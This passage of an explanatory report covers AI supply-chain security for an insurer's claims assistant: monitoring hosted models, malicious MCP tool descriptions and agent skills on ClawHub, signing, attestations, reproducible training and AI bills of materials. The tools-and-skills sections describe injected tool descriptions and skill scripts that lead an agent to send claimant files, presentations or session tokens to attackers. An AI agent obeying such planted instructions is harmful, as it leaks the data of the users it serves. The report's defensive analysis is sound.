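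Even a dated model name may fix only the weights, leaving the provider able to change its filters, standing instructions or quantization. Providers also eventually retire dated versions. The insurer should find out what the name covers, how much notice it will get, and whether it can run the replacement alongside the old version before switching.

### Finding the change that caused the trouble

Ordinary software often fails with an error message that points to the faulty part, whereas AI systems tend to keep running and give worse answers. Cesarano and Monperrus call this the observability gap. Their example is the team described earlier, whose retrieval system got worse after three changes in two weeks.

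If the team had kept the old index, filter and system prompt, it could work out what happened by rerunning past questions through all eight combinations of old and new versions. With 100 questions, that would take 800 replies. It would also expose a problem that appears only when two changes are combined. For example, the new filter might be harmless with the old index but delete most of what the new index returns.

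If the system also calls a hosted model that changed in the same two weeks, the team can still restore its own three parts. If the answers stay bad after that, the provider's change is the likely cause, but the team cannot undo it.

Cesarano and Monperrus want serving software to tag every response with the model, prompt template, index snapshot, filter configuration and sampling settings that produced it, so that operators can trace such changes. They found no mainstream serving software that does this, so an operator may have to add the tags itself. For a hosted model, the tag can hold only the version name that the provider returns, which the insurer has to take on trust.

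### Tools and skills: text that acts like code

An agent acts through tools, which are programs it can call to look up a record or send an email. Many tools run on outside servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The server describes each tool in ordinary language, and the model uses the description to decide when and how to call the tool. Agents may treat these descriptions as instructions (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026).

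A supplier can therefore influence an agent without exploiting any bug. Suppose the insurer's assistant used an outside tool to estimate repair costs. If the supplier wrote in the tool's description that accurate estimates require the claimant's whole file, the model might start sending it. The supplier could add this after the insurer had approved the tool. The insurer can save a hash of each description and stop the assistant when one changes, but it can't do the same for the program on the supplier's server.

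A skill is a folder with written instructions for a task and, often, scripts that help carry it out. The agent loads the instructions when a task seems to call for them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a skill runs on the user's computer with the user's permissions, whereas the code behind an MCP tool typically runs on a separately administered server.

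*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a skill whose instructions explain how to edit a presentation and then require the agent to run a backup script. The script uploads the presentation to a stranger's server. A reviewer has to read the instructions and the script together to spot the problem, because the backup step looks sensible in the instructions and many legitimate skills have scripts that upload files.

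A skill can also connect an agent to an outside server without the user noticing. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill that sent every matching query through a server the attacker controlled. The queries could include stock symbols, portfolio identifiers and session tokens, and a session token can give whoever holds it access to an account. The agent sent this data as part of its normal work, so the attacker didn't need to break into anything.

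### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, became very popular in early 2026, and people share skills for it on a public registry called ClawHub. The security company Koi (2026) audited the registry that winter. Most of the malicious skills it found came with professional-looking documentation with instructions to first install a "prerequisite", which was malware that stole passwords and keys.

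In a much larger study, Zhao and colleagues ran their scanner on all 66,157 skills in a ClawHub snapshot from 20 April 2026, and it flagged 2,473. They tested those in isolation, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious, about a quarter of the flagged skills. The table lists this count with others from 2026.

| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
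| Liu and colleagues, January | 98,380 in two other registries | 157 | 0.2% |
| Koi, about 1 February | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | About 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 20 April | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 | 0.9% |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 | 0.3% |

The falling share of malicious skills on ClawHub is hard to interpret because the registry grew more than twentyfold, its operators removed many known malicious skills as it grew, and the studies used different methods. Koc and colleagues' count of 206 comes from the registry's own automated verdicts, whereas Zhao and colleagues relied on human review. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills but counted republished copies separately, so one attacker who keeps republishing a skill can inflate the total. Zhao and colleagues' figure is the best documented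 for a single date, though it leaves out any malicious skills their scanner missed.

Two publishers accounted for 552 (88%) of the 627 malicious skills. By 15 July ClawHub had removed every malicious skill from both, and only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry. Banning a few accounts is evidently worthwhile, but new ones are easy to create. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

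Feedback from other users gives little warning about harmful skills on ClawHub, where 78% of skills had no stars and no comments in June, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). The registry's scanners were also unreliable. Xiong and Zhang had two people judge 180 skills, and the three scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that these people thought deserved a review. The estimates apply to a pool of only 276 skills, and a skill could deserve review without being malicious. But Koc and colleagues also found that scanners rarely agreed, with 82% of flagged skills flagged by just one of three. Scanners disagree partly because some look for known malware in the files and others for risky instructions, so a clean result from one scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

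*MalSkillBench* (2026) found that most of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills it examined were ordinary supply-chain attacks delivered as skills, so the ordinary defences help. The insurer could allow only skills that an engineer has read in full, install them from its own copy, and run the agent under an account that can't reach the claims database. It should apply the same rules to later versions, since new instructions can do as much harm as new code.

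### What the insurer can monitor

A fixed set of test cases is the most direct way to detect a change in a hosted model. The insurer might choose 500 closed claims with known correct outcomes, masked like any other claims it sends out. The set needs to include claims that staff rightly rejected as well as ones they paid. Otherwise, a model that approves everything will score 100%, the same flaw as in the first prime-number test.

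Suppose the model gets 460 of 500 claims right one week and 440 the next. If the insurer compares only the two totals, the fall of four percentage points could be chance. But because the claims are the same, the insurer can compare the results claim by claim. Say 30 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If the model hadn't changed, those 40 should split about evenly, and 30 or more would go from right to wrong by chance only about once in 900 comparisons.

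That figure also helps engineers choose an alarm threshold. If the insurer tested daily, a threshold crossed by chance once in 40 runs would give about nine false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore the alarm. A threshold crossed by chance once in 900 runs would give one false alarm about every two and a half years. The calculation assumes that each claim varies independently, so engineers should first run the set several times in one day to see how much the replies vary from run to run. They should also replace some claims now and then, particularly if the provider trains on customers' requests.

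Drift alarms monitor live replies for changes in measures such as length, refusal rate or which documents the search returns. The insurer could add the average suggested payment. These alarms cover situations missing from the test set, but changes unrelated to the model can also trigger them. After a big storm, for example, suggested payments will rise because the claims have changed. If the fixed test results stay the same, the model probably isn't the cause. Both kinds of monitoring could miss a dormant backdoor, as other tests do.

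The insurer's hosted model needs this monitoring even though it is only a backup. Claims rarely reach it, so it could change several times in a year without anyone noticing until the local model fails. The insurer should run the test set on it every week, and occasionally send it an hour's worth of real claims that handlers then check with particular care. The hosted model will probably need its own prompt and program for reading its replies, because the ones tuned for the local model may not suit it.

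Neither model helps if the shared gateway fails, as it would after a malicious release. The last fallback is for staff to settle claims by hand. Practising this for an afternoon would show how many claims they can handle in a day, and whether they can still open the policy documents with the assistant switched off.

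## Checking where a component came from

The insurer can check the origin of the gateway, the base model and the contractor's fine-tuned version, but not of the provider's hosted model. Four checks are available, listed from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What a successful check shows | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | The file is identical to the one whose hash the publisher listed | The publisher's own file, or the listed hash |
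| Signature | Someone with a particular key or account approved the file | A thief may have used the key, or the signer may not have known the file was harmful |
| Build attestation | A named build system vouches that it made the file from named inputs | The inputs, or the build system itself |
| Reproducible build | Anyone who repeats the build gets the same file | The source code and other inputs |

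A harmful file can pass all four.

### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is excellent evidence that two files are identical. The weak point is usually the source of the expected hash. If that hash comes from the same web page as the file, an attacker who controls the page can change both.

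A signature reduces this problem because a publisher can sign many releases with one key. The insurer can obtain the public key once, with care, and keep its own copy.

Who signed the file also matters. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, compares Linux distributions such as Debian with registries such as PyPI. Debian builds packages on its own machines from source code that vetted packagers upload, then signs the result. PyPI and similar registries accept finished packages from anyone with an account. When a registry signs such a package, its signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since the upload. An attacker who uploads malware with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as the real developers.

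LiteLLM's experience shows that signing keys can be awkward to use. Before October, LiteLLM told users how to check its container images against a public key in its code repository. The more convenient method looked up the key by release tag, so it relied on tag protection rules that anyone with the owner's access could have changed. After the October attack, LiteLLM replaced its signing key, and users with a copy of the old key needed a trustworthy way to learn about the new one. The company added the new key's fingerprint to its incident post a week later.

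### Sigstore: signing without a stored key

Sigstore, an open-source project, avoids long-lived keys. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* (2026), from a company that sells secured open-source software, describes the process:

1. The publisher's release pipeline obtains a token that identifies it, for example from GitHub.
2. The pipeline creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity for about 10 minutes.
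3. The pipeline signs the file and discards the secret key.
4. A timestamp service or a public log called Rekor records the time.
5. Anyone who later checks the signature also checks that the recorded time falls within those 10 minutes.

The user must then check whose identity is in the certificate. Anyone with a suitable account can obtain a valid Sigstore signature, so the insurer's rule should specify the expected project and release workflow. Even a project's name can be misleading. Nesbitt recounts that npm used to tie publishing permission to a repository's name, which can pass to a new owner, instead of its permanent ID. Since October 2026, npm has cancelled such permissions after 48 hours if nobody validates them.

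Sigstore had a serious flaw until 22 November 2026. It accepted a degenerate public key for which one fixed signature was valid for every file. An attacker with a single stolen identity token could get a certificate for that key. The certificate was meant to last 10 minutes, but it worked indefinitely because the attacker could reuse the same signature and its original timestamp for any file. The maintainers fixed the flaw on the day Chainguard reported it. The insurer should check that its own verification software includes the fix, since an old copy might still accept the forged signatures.

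### Signing a model

A model usually consists of several files, and a signature on the weights alone would not protect the chat template. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing whole models in April 2025 and a specification for the signature format that June. The tool hashes each file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The publisher can sign with Sigstore, an ordinary key or a company certificate. If someone changes one weight or one line of the template, the signature check fails.

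Hashing a model takes little time. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second can process that in under two and a half minutes.

NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in March 2025. On public hubs, a deployer cannot count on finding a signature, and a signature on a volunteer's quantized model would identify the volunteer, not the original developer. The insurer can still sign the copy it has approved and set its servers to load only that copy.

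Model developers can also use signatures during training. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an insider who alters a recent checkpoint and then forces the training run to restart from it. A pipeline that signs each checkpoint and verifies the signature before continuing will reject the altered copy, unless the insider can use the signing key.

### Attestations and the SLSA levels

A signature on a model shows who approved it, but not how it was made. An attestation adds that information. The usual format comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps that produce software. Each in-toto statement contains a hash identifying a file, the type of claim being made about it, and the claim itself. The insurer's contractor could provide a statement that identifies the fine-tuned weights and lists the hashes of the base model, the 40,000 insurance claims and the training script.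 A project's owner can also use in-toto to specify which steps must happen and who may carry out each one, so that a checker can detect a missing or unauthorised step.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a specification for judging how far to trust such records. SLSA's *Build* sets out these levels:

| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | None |
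| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Against mistakes and poor documentation |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | The build service is hardened | Against tampering during the build |

At Level 1, a dishonest developer could write a false record by hand. Level 2 makes this harder because the build service writes the record. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from each other and prevent the programs it runs from accessing its signing keys.

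Version 1.2 of SLSA has a separate track for source code. Level 2 of that track covers the history and origin of changes, and Level 3 covers the continuous enforcement of technical controls on them. SLSA also describes a track for detecting tampering with the core components of the build environment. A supplier who claims "SLSA Level 3" should therefore specify the track.

Package registries have adopted attestations unevenly. Nesbitt found that npm has offered build records since April 2023 and has created them by default since July 2025 for packages that use trusted publishing. PyPI made attestations generally available in November 2024, but the ones its standard publishing tool creates record which approved publisher uploaded a file, not how the file was built. The attestation for a recent version of pip, the standard Python installer, is one of these upload records. An insurer that asks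 only whether a package "has an attestation" could easily mistake an upload record for a build record. Nesbitt also cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, which found that the main obstacles to adoption were complex implementation and unclear communication.

### Two malicious releases

In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library. The first malicious versions came from the project's own release workflow and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded later versions with a leaked token and without attestations. Requiring an attestation for every release would have blocked only the later versions. According to Nesbitt, the difference also helped investigators work out where each release had come from.

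The October LiteLLM release would have passed a signature check, because LiteLLM's own pipeline signed it after fetching code from the attacker's repository. A policy that also required the code to come from the expected repository would have rejected it, as long as the attestation recorded where the pipeline had fetched the code. LiteLLM keeps its release workflow in a separate repository, so an attestation that identified only that repository would have looked normal.

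Comparing the release with the public source code would have revealed the tampering without any attestation. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, reports that the security company SafeDep compared the hash of every file in the source package with the project's public history. The release did not match the code its tag pointed to. The closest match was a commit made almost two hours later, but five files had been edited. Four of the edits also appeared in legitimate releases. The fifth added a line that made the build include the malware, which was in no public commit.

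Because of those four harmless edits, a rule requiring an exact match would also have blocked legitimate LiteLLM releases. The insurer would need to allow the known differences and have an engineer review any others. Attackers could still put malware in the official repository, but then outsiders would have a chance to see it before the release.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if the same source code and build environment always produce bit-for-bit identical files. Suppose an intruder alters the gateway's build server so that it adds malware to every release. The server could still sign each release and issue a plausible record of its source code. But if the insurer, or anyone else, built the same source on a clean machine, the hash of their file would differ from that of the release. Users would therefore no longer have to trust the supplier's build server.

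This check works for much ordinary software, though developers often have to remove details that vary between builds first, such as a build date stored in the file. Because it compares two builds of the same source code, it can't detect malicious code in that source.

NCSC-NZ recommends reproducible builds for models too. It suggests that developers release a model's components with build instructions, so that users can create the final model and verify it "with a checksum or similar method". The components would help an inspector, and a checksum would work for steps such as packaging, but present methods generally don't allow users to verify a model's training this way.

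### The verifiability gap

Cesarano and Monperrus call a component verifiable if a recipient can independently confirm that it is what its producer claims. Trained models generally aren't verifiable in this sense, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines normally produce different weights.

One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but they divide additions among thousands of small units that may finish in a different order each time. The differences slightly change the weights, which affects the next step, and the effect grows over millions of steps. Different drivers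 or versions of the training software can also alter the results.

If the insurer repeated the provider's training and got a different hash, it would learn nothing about tampering, because an honest run would probably produce a mismatch too. An intruder who took over the training machines could plant a backdoor and still deliver a model with valid attestations. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto move the problem without solving it, since the recipient now has to trust both the record's signer and the machines it describes.

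Repeating a training run can expose interference with the training process, but not poisoned data. Even if training were perfectly repeatable and the attestation were accurate, an auditor who repeated the run on the same poisoned data would get a model with the same backdoor. Detecting the poisoning requires examining the data or the model's behaviour.

### Checking the repeatable steps

Cesarano and Monperrus think the most practical approach is to rely on an attestation only for the training step. Preparing data, saving files and quantizing weights can usually give identical results each time, so an auditor can repeat these steps and compare hashes.

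This would help the insurer if it wanted to use a volunteer's quantized copy of a well-known model. An engineer could download the original weights, run the same version of the quantization program with the same settings, and compare the result with the volunteer's copy. If they matched, the insurer would no longer have to trust the volunteer. The check would take perhaps a few hours of computing, compared with months for training the model. But it would leave the training step unchecked, and that is where an attacker could most easily plant a backdoor.

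### Making training repeatable

Training can sometimes be repeated exactly. Common training frameworks have settings that force operations into a fixed order, which usually slows training, but the results may still change with a different processor or software version. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh reproduced training exactly across different types of NVIDIA processor. The trainer computed at higher precision than needed, rounded the results, and recorded how it had rounded borderline cases so that an auditor with a different processor could round them the same way.

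Their largest model had 117 million weights, a small fraction of the size of most current language models. The auditor also has to pay for a second training run and needs access to all the data. That isn't feasible for the insurer's base model, but it is more feasible for the contractor's fine-tuning, which might take a day on one machine. The insurer already owns the 40,000 claims and could ask the contractor to use fixed-order settings on a specified processor. It could then repeat the run for perhaps a few hundred dollars. If the hashes matched, nobody at the contractor could have altered the weights after an honest run. The insurer would still have to compare the claims used with those it sent.

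### Comparing runs statistically

When a second run doesn't reproduce the first exactly, an auditor can check whether the two results are close enough. The auditor must first know how much honest runs vary, which takes several runs and would be very expensive for a large model. An attacker can also hide a backdoor within normal variation, as the traffic-sign detector's tiny loss of accuracy suggests.

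Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, reduces the computation needed for the comparison. The trainer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The auditor repeats only some of the training segments between checkpoints and accepts each one if the resulting weights are close enough to the next checkpoint.

The savings depend on how much of the run the attacker changed. Suppose training has 1,000 segments and the attacker tampered with 10. An auditor who repeats 50 at random has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of them. To reach 95%, the auditor must repeat about 260, more than a quarter of the run. These figures assume that every tampered segment fails the comparison. Congyu Fang and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) that this assumption is unsafe, because an attacker can exploit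 the allowed difference to make a false record pass.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof of training avoids that tolerance. The trainer commits to a dataset and a model, then produces a mathematical proof that a stated procedure produced the model from the dataset. The auditor can check the proof quickly without seeing the data or the weights, which would suit a provider that wants to keep both secret.

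The main difficulty is producing the proof. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) tested their system, Kaizen, on an image model with 10 million weights. Each training step, using 16 images, took about 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and a 10-billion-weight language model has a thousand times as many weights. Checking the proof took only 130 milliseconds. Faster methods may follow, but even a perfect proof would cover only the training procedure, so a provider that trained on poisoned data could still produce a valid one.

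### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A provider could use this to show that a particular training program ran on particular data. It could also show that its server had loaded weights with a particular hash, which would give customers of a hosted model some of the evidence they now lack.

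The slowdown depends on how much data has to leave the protected area. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) measured training on four protected graphics processors. Each training step took on average 8 times as long as without protection, and up to 41.6 times as long for one model, mainly because the processors had to encrypt everything they sent each other. Newer processors can encrypt these links in hardware, which should reduce the slowdown considerably. Cesarano and Monperrus nevertheless describe trusted hardware as promising but not yet available at the scale of the largest training runs.

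The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack. Using equipment costing under $1,000, they intercepted data travelling between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the keys that Intel systems use to sign attestations. On AMD systems, they extracted signing keys from software running inside the protected area, but not AMD's attestation keys. With the Intel keys, an attacker could make an unprotected machine, including one with NVIDIA graphics processors, appear protected.

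The attack requires physical access to the server, so it matters mainly if the insurer is worried about the provider itself rather than an outsider who breaks in over the internet. The provider or its cloud company controls the building. An insurer that relies on such an attestation should ask who can open the servers, as well as which processor signed the attestation.

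## What suppliers disclose about development

When the insurer cannot repeat or inspect a step itself, it has to rely on its suppliers' account of that step. A supplier can be mistaken or dishonest, so its account is weaker evidence than a matching hash. But the account covers things that no hash can show, such as where the training data came from and who labelled it.

### What an analyst needs to know

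| Fact | Threat it bears on | A useful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data sources | Poisoning; leaks of private data | Named datasets with versions, dates and hashes |
| Base model | A backdoor inherited from an earlier model | The exact version and its hash |
| Training steps | Tampering between stages | Who carried out each step, when, and on whose machines |
| Dependencies | Malicious or flawed packages | A machine-readable list that includes transitive packages |
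| Tests | Failures that nobody looked for | What the supplier tested, on which version, with which filters |
| Known flaws | Attacks on published weaknesses | Open flaws, and when the supplier expects to fix them |
| Subcontractors | Break-ins beyond the supplier | Names, and what each one can read or change |

Vague answers are of little use to the insurer, which can rule out almost nothing if a supplier says only that it trained on "publicly available web text". A supplier that names one month's snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, allows the insurer to check later whether a newly discovered attack affected that snapshot.

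Suppliers also have gaps in their knowledge. The insurer's contractor can describe its fine-tuning in detail, but it can only repeat what the publisher has said about the base model. The insurer should ask the contractor to mark which answers are second-hand.

### The ordinary software list

The SBOM is the most developed form of disclosure. The July 2026 edition of the minimum elements from CISA and its partners has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as its author, date and signature. The other eight describe each component: its name, producer, version, identifiers, license, hash, hash algorithm, and relationships to other components.

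The 2021 edition required only top-level dependencies. The new edition also covers transitive dependencies, so a customer who hears of a flaw in a package can conclude that the product is unaffected if the package isn't listed, provided the list is complete. If the gateway's maintainers left out a package, the insurer might ignore a relevant warning.

Authors must now also say whether they don't know a missing fact or are withholding it. If the contractor knows who produced a package and won't say, the insurer can negotiate, but if the contractor doesn't know, the insurer may have to investigate the package or replace it.

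Every new version needs a new list. Hosted services may change so often that the lists could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer, as the agencies acknowledge. The insurer could ask its provider for a list it can fetch automatically, and could then save a copy whenever the test results change.

The agencies name two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, that both software and people can read. According to Sheh and Geappen, both formats have added fields for a model's training datasets, origin, licensing and integrity. The minimum elements apply to AI software but include no fields specific to AI. For those, CISA refers readers to a G7 document.

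### The G7's additions for AI

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published its minimum elements for an SBOM for AI in May 2026. Cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. They treat AI systems as software, so their list adds to the ordinary SBOM and does not replace it. It has 50 fields in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Fields | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
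| Metadata | 10 | Author of the list, signature, date, tool that generated it |
| System-level properties | 9 | Components, data flows, whether user data improves the model |
| Models | 13 | Producer, version, hash, training methods, lineage |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Origin, sensitivity, hash, license |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; link to a hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, links to known flaws |
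| Key performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime |

The elements listed in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, are voluntary. The document creates no legal requirement or technical standard, although some countries' laws may already require some of the same information. ANSSI expects the text to change as the technology does.

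The G7 list covers the base model and the data more thoroughly than the insurer's seven questions do. Its model description includes lineage, meaning which earlier model the supplier fine-tuned or distilled. It also allows several producers for one model, so a supplier can list both the company that trained the model and the company that fine-tuned it. The general SBOM allows only one producer per component.

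It is weaker on subcontractors because it has no field listing everyone who can reach the supplier's systems. A data-labelling company might appear under a dataset's origin, and an outside service under the system's data flows, but a cloud company like the one through which attackers entered Fireworks could easily be missing. The working group also considered a field for how much a system can do without human approval, but left it out partly because countries may handle autonomy under safety rules. The insurer should still ask about this, because it affects how much damage a tampered model could do.

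Many fields can contain a description or a link instead of a fixed value. That lets suppliers explain complicated training, but a program can't easily compare two descriptions, and a linked page can change without any change to the list.

### A sample entry

In this example, the contractor, Northgate, supplies a fine-tuned model called Claims Drafter. The names and values below are invented, and a real entry would give the full hashes.

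| Field | Entry | What the insurer can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model name and version | Claims Drafter 1.3 | Match it with the version on its server |
| Model producer | Larch Project (original training); Northgate (fine-tuning) | Contact the right company about a problem |
| Model hash | SHA-256: 9f2c… | Compare it with the delivered file |
| Lineage | Fine-tuned from Larch 8B, version 2.1, SHA-256: 41be… | Compare it with the base model it approved |
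| Training methods | Supervised fine-tuning, three passes through the data | Repeat the run, if Northgate supplies the script and settings |
| Fine-tuning data | 39,412 of the insurer's 40,000 claims; duplicates removed | Ask for the other 588 and check that they are duplicates |
| Base model's data | Unknown to Northgate | Look for a summary from the Larch Project |
| Data sensitivity | Medical details; names masked | Search the files for names |
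| Infrastructure software | Link to an ordinary SBOM with 212 packages | Scan the packages for known flaws |
| Known flaws | None known on 1 December 2026 | Ask what Northgate checked |
| Security test results | Withheld | Ask for them under a confidentiality agreement |

Northgate itself reported every value in the middle column, and signing the list would not prove them accurate. The insurer can confirm the model's hash in minutes. It can also generate its own list of packages from the delivered software and check for any Northgate left out. It has no similar tool to tell from a model's weights whether a dataset went undeclared.

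Even an accurate entry would not show that Claims Drafter is safe. Larch 8B could contain a backdoor that neither company knows about. Both hashes would still match, and "none known" would be an honest answer.

### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Developers also publish documents for people to read. A model card describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. A datasheet or dataset card describes a dataset's contents, collection method and known biases. A system card usually covers a whole product, including its filters and the developer's safety tests, and can run to hundreds of pages.

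Sheh and Geappen compare a model card to the nutrition label on food, and a bill of materials to the list of ingredients. The insurer needs both. It might learn from the model card that the base model handles legal deadlines badly, which matters for letters about appeals but would not appear in a list of packages. It would learn from the SBOM that the serving software includes a package with a known flaw, which would rarely appear in a model card.

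### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has disclosure rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their providers owe information to three audiences:

- The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can request technical documentation about training and testing.
- Companies that build the model into their own systems must receive documentation of its capabilities and limits, including information about its training data.
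- The public must be able to read a summary of the training data.

Providers of models under a free and open-source license don't have to supply the first two unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The insurer's base model may qualify for this exemption, and its publisher might then have to provide only the public summary. The contractor probably doesn't have to provide a summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on these duties only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power used in the original training.

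The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. The insurer could use this channel if a provider refused to hand over the documentation it owes.

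### The training-data summary

The AI Office's template for the public summary is a six-page form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its three sections. The first identifies the provider, the model and the broad types of training data. The second covers the data sources: public datasets, private datasets, material crawled from the web, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The third covers how the provider respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

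Providers have to publish the summary by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, on their website and wherever they distribute the model. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the template is a minimum and requires less detail about licensed data. According to *EU AI Act*, a dataset compiled from the published summaries, providers report the quantity of text, images, audio and video only in broad bands.

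Lawmakers intended the summary mainly for people who want to enforce their rights, such as authors whose books a company may have used. A security analyst can use its list of sources to see where an attacker could have planted malicious data, but the template doesn't require the hashes needed to check whether a particular file has changed.

### How complete the summaries are

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They scored these on 242 checks, giving full, half or zero marks for each and more weight to important questions.

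Apertus, a Swiss open model, scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Phi-4's document scored 33.3% and 24.5%. Its answer to whether public data was used in training was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

The number of summaries then rose quickly. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group where two of the three researchers work, counted 39 on 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the group's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with 46 other models that appeared to need a summary but had none. The prospect of fines probably contributed to the increase, although the group had also spent longer searching.

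The quality of the summaries has not kept up. The lab has graded 64 of the 80 for usefulness, and only 11 received an A or B, while 26 received a C+, C or C- and 27 received a D+ or worse. The best grades went mostly to small developers and public projects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most of Anthropic's models received a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

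In August the lab gave examples of missing information that would matter to the insurer:

- Most providers said they used Common Crawl, but not which version.
- None named the websites it had crawled itself, although the template has a field for this.
- Some used phrases such as "may use", which leave open whether the company took the step at all.
- OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

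If researchers discovered that attackers had poisoned one month's Common Crawl snapshot, the insurer could not tell from most of these summaries whether its model was affected.

Blankvoort and colleagues counted the template's optional fields as if they were compulsory, so a provider could get a low grade without having broken the law. A model can also score well without much disclosure. Bria's image model earned an A for usefulness in the January assessment partly because the company said it had trained only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data.

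California's law has produced similar results. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions and left out details of particular datasets.

### The Transparency Index

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies' disclosures on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator on which a company had disclosed enough. Several indicators directly concern the supply chain, such as which models the developer built on, whether it publishes a change log, and whether it says how far it quantizes the model it serves to customers. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six.

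The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The fall in 2025 probably overstates the loss of transparency. Only nine indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. Every company in the 2024 index had also submitted a report, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

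Comparing companies within 2025 is safer, because all of them were scored on the same indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* states that xAI and Midjourney shared no information about the data used to build their models. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher than the rest, so the insurer may find a more open supplier among them. Downloadable weights did not reliably indicate a high score, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of their main models but averaged only 30.

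The companies revealed least about training data, computing power, how people used their models, and the effects of that use. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, the insurer can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or memorized answers.

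The index gives points for disclosure, not for good practice. A company could earn one by clearly describing a weak security measure.

### Empty fields and false ones

Documentation on public hubs is also often missing or incomplete. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2% of models had a model card. Cesarano and Monperrus cite another study, which found that records of models' origins were widely incomplete and rarely signed.

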